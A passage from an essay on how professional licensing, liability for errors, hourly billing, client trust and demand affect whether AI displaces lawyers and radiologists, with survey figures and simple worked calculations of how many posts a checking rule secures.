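The projections are poor evidence for the pyramid, even though they fit it, with secretaries losing jobs, paralegal jobs staying flat and lawyers gaining jobs. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it assumes technology will advance at its historical pace and makes only cautious adjustments for AI, because it has no data on how AI's effects will differ between industries. It warns that its methods probably won't give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than that.

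Lawyers' own fears also vary with rank. Colliander reports that in a Bloomberg Law survey of 1,082 lawyers, published in November 2026, 36 percent of junior associates and 16 percent of partners feared that AI would replace them. These fears don't show how many lawyers will lose their jobs. The difference may have as much to do with age as with rank, since a partner who plans to retire in five years could expect AI to do partners' work in ten and still not worry.

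### What a licence protects

Each US state's highest court sets its own rules for practising law, but most states require a law degree, a pass in the bar exam and a finding of good character. Someone without a licence generally may not advise a client on her case or represent her in court, so a client who wants someone to represent her in court has to hire a lawyer, however good AI gets. A company that sells a chatbot's legal advice risks breaking the same rule.

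The rule requiring a lawyer's involvement has gaps. People may represent themselves, so a tenant can ask a chatbot how to answer an eviction claim and file the answer under her own name. A company's legal department already has licensed lawyers, who can use AI to do work they used to send to outside firms. The rule also doesn't set how much of the work a lawyer must do. If a debt-collection letter takes a lawyer an hour to write but three minutes to approve when AI drafts it, one lawyer can lawfully do the work of 20.

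Regulators can also change the rules. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts in the small-claims courts. The system may not suggest case law, and named solicitors are responsible for what it produces. The firm still needs licensed solicitors, but a very small number can be enough. In Sweden, according to Realtid, lawyers have left the established firm Setterwalls to build a practice around AI.

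Ownership rules also affect how quickly law firms automate. Most US states let only lawyers own law firms, and partners who take home each year's profits have little reason to spend them on software that will pay off after they retire. Arizona dropped its ban on outside owners in 2021, and in February 2025 it licensed a law firm owned by the accounting company KPMG. Outside investors can wait longer for a return, so firms may automate faster in states that follow Arizona.

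### Liability for mistakes

A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it. If it cites an invented case, the judge can fine or suspend her, as has happened to many lawyers who trusted AI, and a client who loses money through her carelessness can sue. An AI system can't pay a fine or lose a licence, so clients and courts want a lawyer's name on the work, and the lawyer has good reason to check it before signing.

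How much checking liability buys depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose AI drafts a routine contract with a serious error once in 500 times, a lawyer's review catches 60 percent of these errors and the review costs $300. Review prevents an error in 0.12 percent of contracts, so it pays for itself only if the average error would cost more than

$$\frac{300}{0.002 \times 0.6} = \$250{,}000.$$

A bank lending $50 million would pay a lawyer to review the AI's work, but a shop renting a photocopier would not. If AI became ten times as reliable, the deal size above which review is worth paying for would rise to $2.5 million. An insurer could then cover the remaining errors for less than a lawyer charges to look for them, or the AI company could accept liability itself. The law may still require a lawyer's signature, but the client would then be paying for the signature rather than the review.

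Liability currently creates some work for junior lawyers. According to the Bloomberg Law survey, associates do much of the checking of AI's output, and 76 percent of the lawyers surveyed worried about AI acting wrongly or out of control. But the partner who signs the work is also responsible for the associate's mistakes, so if she has to check both drafts, she has no legal reason to prefer an associate's to a chatbot's. The Swedish lawyer Agnes Hammarstrand told Realtid that AI may already be better at some tasks than a new graduate in her first six months.

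### Clients' trust and work they keep in-house

Clients disagree about whether their lawyers should use AI. The law firm Norton Rose polled more than 400 US company lawyers and litigation staff in September 2025. Rachel Roosth, a partner at the firm, said some wanted their outside lawyers to use no AI, while others hoped it would lower their bills (Bloomberg Government, *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks*). A client who forbids AI protects the jobs of everyone on her case for as long as she will pay for their hours.

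Trust in a particular person is more durable. A company that has relied on the same partner through three lawsuits may stay with her even if AI would give equally good advice, because she knows its history and has shown that she can keep a secret. That trust gives her time to adapt. Few clients choose a firm for its second-year associates, so associates benefit only indirectly, if the partner keeps bringing in work.

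Clients can also trust their own staff to do the work. Suppose a company pays a law firm $200,000 a year to review supplier contracts. If AI lets the company's two in-house lawyers review them in their spare hours, the firm loses the work, though not to a rival. This breaks no rule on who may practise law, because lawyers are still doing the work. According to the Bloomberg Government article, most in-house litigation teams already use advanced AI, although 59 percent of the company lawyers and staff polled found it challenging to manage the litigation risks that AI brings.

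### Billing by the hour

Most law firms charge for their lawyers' time, which gives them a reason to adopt AI slowly. If an associate spends ten hours on research at $500 an hour, the client pays $5,000. If AI cuts the time to five hours, the bill falls to $2,500, and the firm loses the other $2,500 unless it finds her another five hours of billable work. The firm can't charge for the original ten hours either. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that lawyers who use AI and charge by the hour "must bill for their actual time".

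The firm could raise its rates instead. Thomson Reuters' *Law firm rates in 2026* (2025) reports that firms believe they can charge more per hour by delivering more value per hour, and clients have so far kept paying. Rates rose an average of 6.5 percent in 2024, the fastest pace since the financial crisis. But the firm in the example would have to double its rate, which would take 11 years at that pace.

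A fixed fee reverses the incentive. If the firm charges $5,000 however long the research takes, its profit rises with every hour AI saves and every associate it can do without. The bar association's committee limited this too, saying that the old flat fee may be unreasonable for work that AI has made much quicker. In a 2024 Thomson Reuters survey, 44 percent of legal professionals expected hourly billing to decline within five years because of generative AI. Firms may not need long hours to prosper, because over the past decade profit per lawyer has grown while billed hours per lawyer have fallen.

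Lawyers' accounts of their work are consistent with the idea that hourly billing slows the gains from AI. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that 83 percent of lawyers use AI and that competition is the main reason firms adopt it, but that efficiency gains have lagged behind. Time spent checking AI's output could also explain the lag, so the survey can't show how much billing matters. Clients may find it hard to judge too, since four in ten law firm respondents in Bloomberg Law's *State of Practice Report* said their firm doesn't disclose AI use on bills at all. Once a few competitors offer the same work at half the price, a firm that has protected its associates' billable hours may have no work for them.

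### Demand for legal services

The average law firm's billed hours grew 2.6 percent in 2024, after growing about 0.1 percent a year from 2007 to 2023. In the second quarter of 2026, associates' and non-equity partners' hours each grew more than 4 percent, according to Miranda. Wolters Kluwer, which sells AI to law firms, expects AI to add to such growth. In *The most reassuring argument about AI and jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) recounts the company's argument that cheaper research and document review will lead clients to ask for more.

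The growth in demand so far doesn't support the argument that cheaper legal work draws in clients. Prices should have fallen first, but in 2024 clients bought more hours at rates that had risen well ahead of inflation. The price of a whole case could still have fallen if each case took fewer hours, though there is no sign of that in the figures. Demand rose for many kinds of work, including a 3.3 percent rise for lawsuits, which companies often can't avoid. This growth has protected lawyers' jobs, but it could end with the next recession whatever happens to AI.

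Wolters Kluwer's argument also relies on AI's weakness at long assignments, citing success rates of 50 to 60 percent on single tasks and around 2 percent on complete projects. The best score on the Remote Labor Index started at a similarly low level but is now 41 percent.

Lichtenberg accepts that demand may grow but expects senior lawyers, rather than beginners, to benefit. He cites an analysis by the consultancy PwC of over a billion job advertisements, which found that entry-level roles in occupations highly exposed to AI had become seven times as likely to require skills that used to come later in a career, such as strategic decision-making.

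The largest unmet demand for legal help comes from people who can't afford a lawyer, and meeting it may create few legal jobs. A plumber owed £400 by a customer would seldom pay a solicitor to recover it. If a service like Garfield.Law takes her case for a few pounds, she gets legal help for the first time, but the case creates perhaps a minute's work for a solicitor.

### Why radiologists kept their jobs

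The slogan became known in radiology, where Geoffrey Hinton's forecast has also had the longest time to come true. By 2023 about 37,500 radiologists were treating Medicare patients in the United States, according to the Neiman Health Policy Institute. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016, when Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. In Works in Progress in September 2025, Deena Mousa put radiologists' average income at $520,000, up 48 percent in ten years, and reported that vacancy rates were at a record high. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year.

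More than three-quarters of the medical AI software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared is for radiology, according to Curtis Langlotz in Stanford University's *Curt Langlotz in Washington Post*. The software typically moves scans showing a suspected stroke to the front of the queue, marks a possible tumour or measures an organ. The radiologist then writes the report. Langlotz still thinks a person and a machine together do better than either alone, though the trials with doctors and chatbots suggest otherwise.

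Part of the explanation lies in the job itself. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI doubled the speed of reading, a radiologist's total output would rise by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2} \approx 1.22,$$

and hospitals would need 18 percent fewer radiologists for the same number of scans. Even if AI did all the reading, they would need 36 percent fewer. Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

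AI is far from taking over all the reading of scans, partly because most cleared tools still look for only one or a few conditions, as they did when Langlotz wrote in 2019. Many also do worse in a new hospital than in the one whose scans the developers used.

Regulation is a separate barrier that would remain even if the software were perfect. The FDA has cleared nearly all radiology AI as an aid to a doctor, and federal rules require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram. Some malpractice policies also exclude diagnoses that AI makes alone, according to Mousa. A hospital that let software report by itself could find that nobody would pay for the report or cover the damages. However, the Lithuanian company Oxipit has had approval in the European Union since 2022 for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays with no radiologist involved, so Europe is the place to look for what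 happens to jobs when this barrier is removed.

Radiologists' numbers and pay went up because demand for scans grew. The limits of the software and the rules can't explain the rise. A rule that a doctor must read every scan preserves existing posts, but it creates new ones only if there are more scans. Demand is growing because populations are ageing and doctors order scans for more and more purposes. The BLS expects the same forces to raise employment of health professionals by 8 percent by 2035. Radiologists need years of specialist training and places are limited, so hospitals couldn't quickly hire more of them, and pay rose instead. Under those conditions, AI that saves a radiologist an hour mostly shortens the queue of unread scans, and it would start to threaten her job only once the queue was gone.

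### How many posts a rule secures

In both professions, a rule that someone with a licence must check each case secures a number of posts that anyone can work out. If there are $V$ cases a year, each check takes at least $m$ hours and a person has $H$ hours a year for checking, the rule secures

$$N = \frac{V m}{H}$$

full-time posts. Suppose a hospital produces 60,000 scans a year, a careful check takes six minutes and a radiologist has 1,500 hours a year for reading. The rule secures four posts. If better software makes a three-minute check acceptable, it secures two, although nobody has changed the rule. If the regulator then lets software report alone on the 60 percent of scans that are normal, less than one post is left. The hospital can keep all four radiologists only if the number of scans grows fivefold or if they have other work to do. Something similar happened in the Swedish screening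 trial, where most mammograms no longer needed a second radiologist.

The two professions differ most in how they treat beginners. Doctors must train in a hospital to become radiologists, and Medicare helps pay for the training. Hospitals therefore have a reason to keep taking trainees even if AI could do some of their work, and in 2025 they offered more places than ever. Law graduates get their licence soon after law school, before they have learned most of the job, and depend on an employer to teach them the rest. US law schools produced about 36,200 graduates in 2025, while the BLS expects 31,500 openings for lawyers a year. No rule requires firms to hire these graduates. The licence keeps chatbots from competing with first-year associates for clients, but it doesn't protect associates from partners at their own firm, who have the same licence and can now do an associate's research with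 AI in an afternoon.
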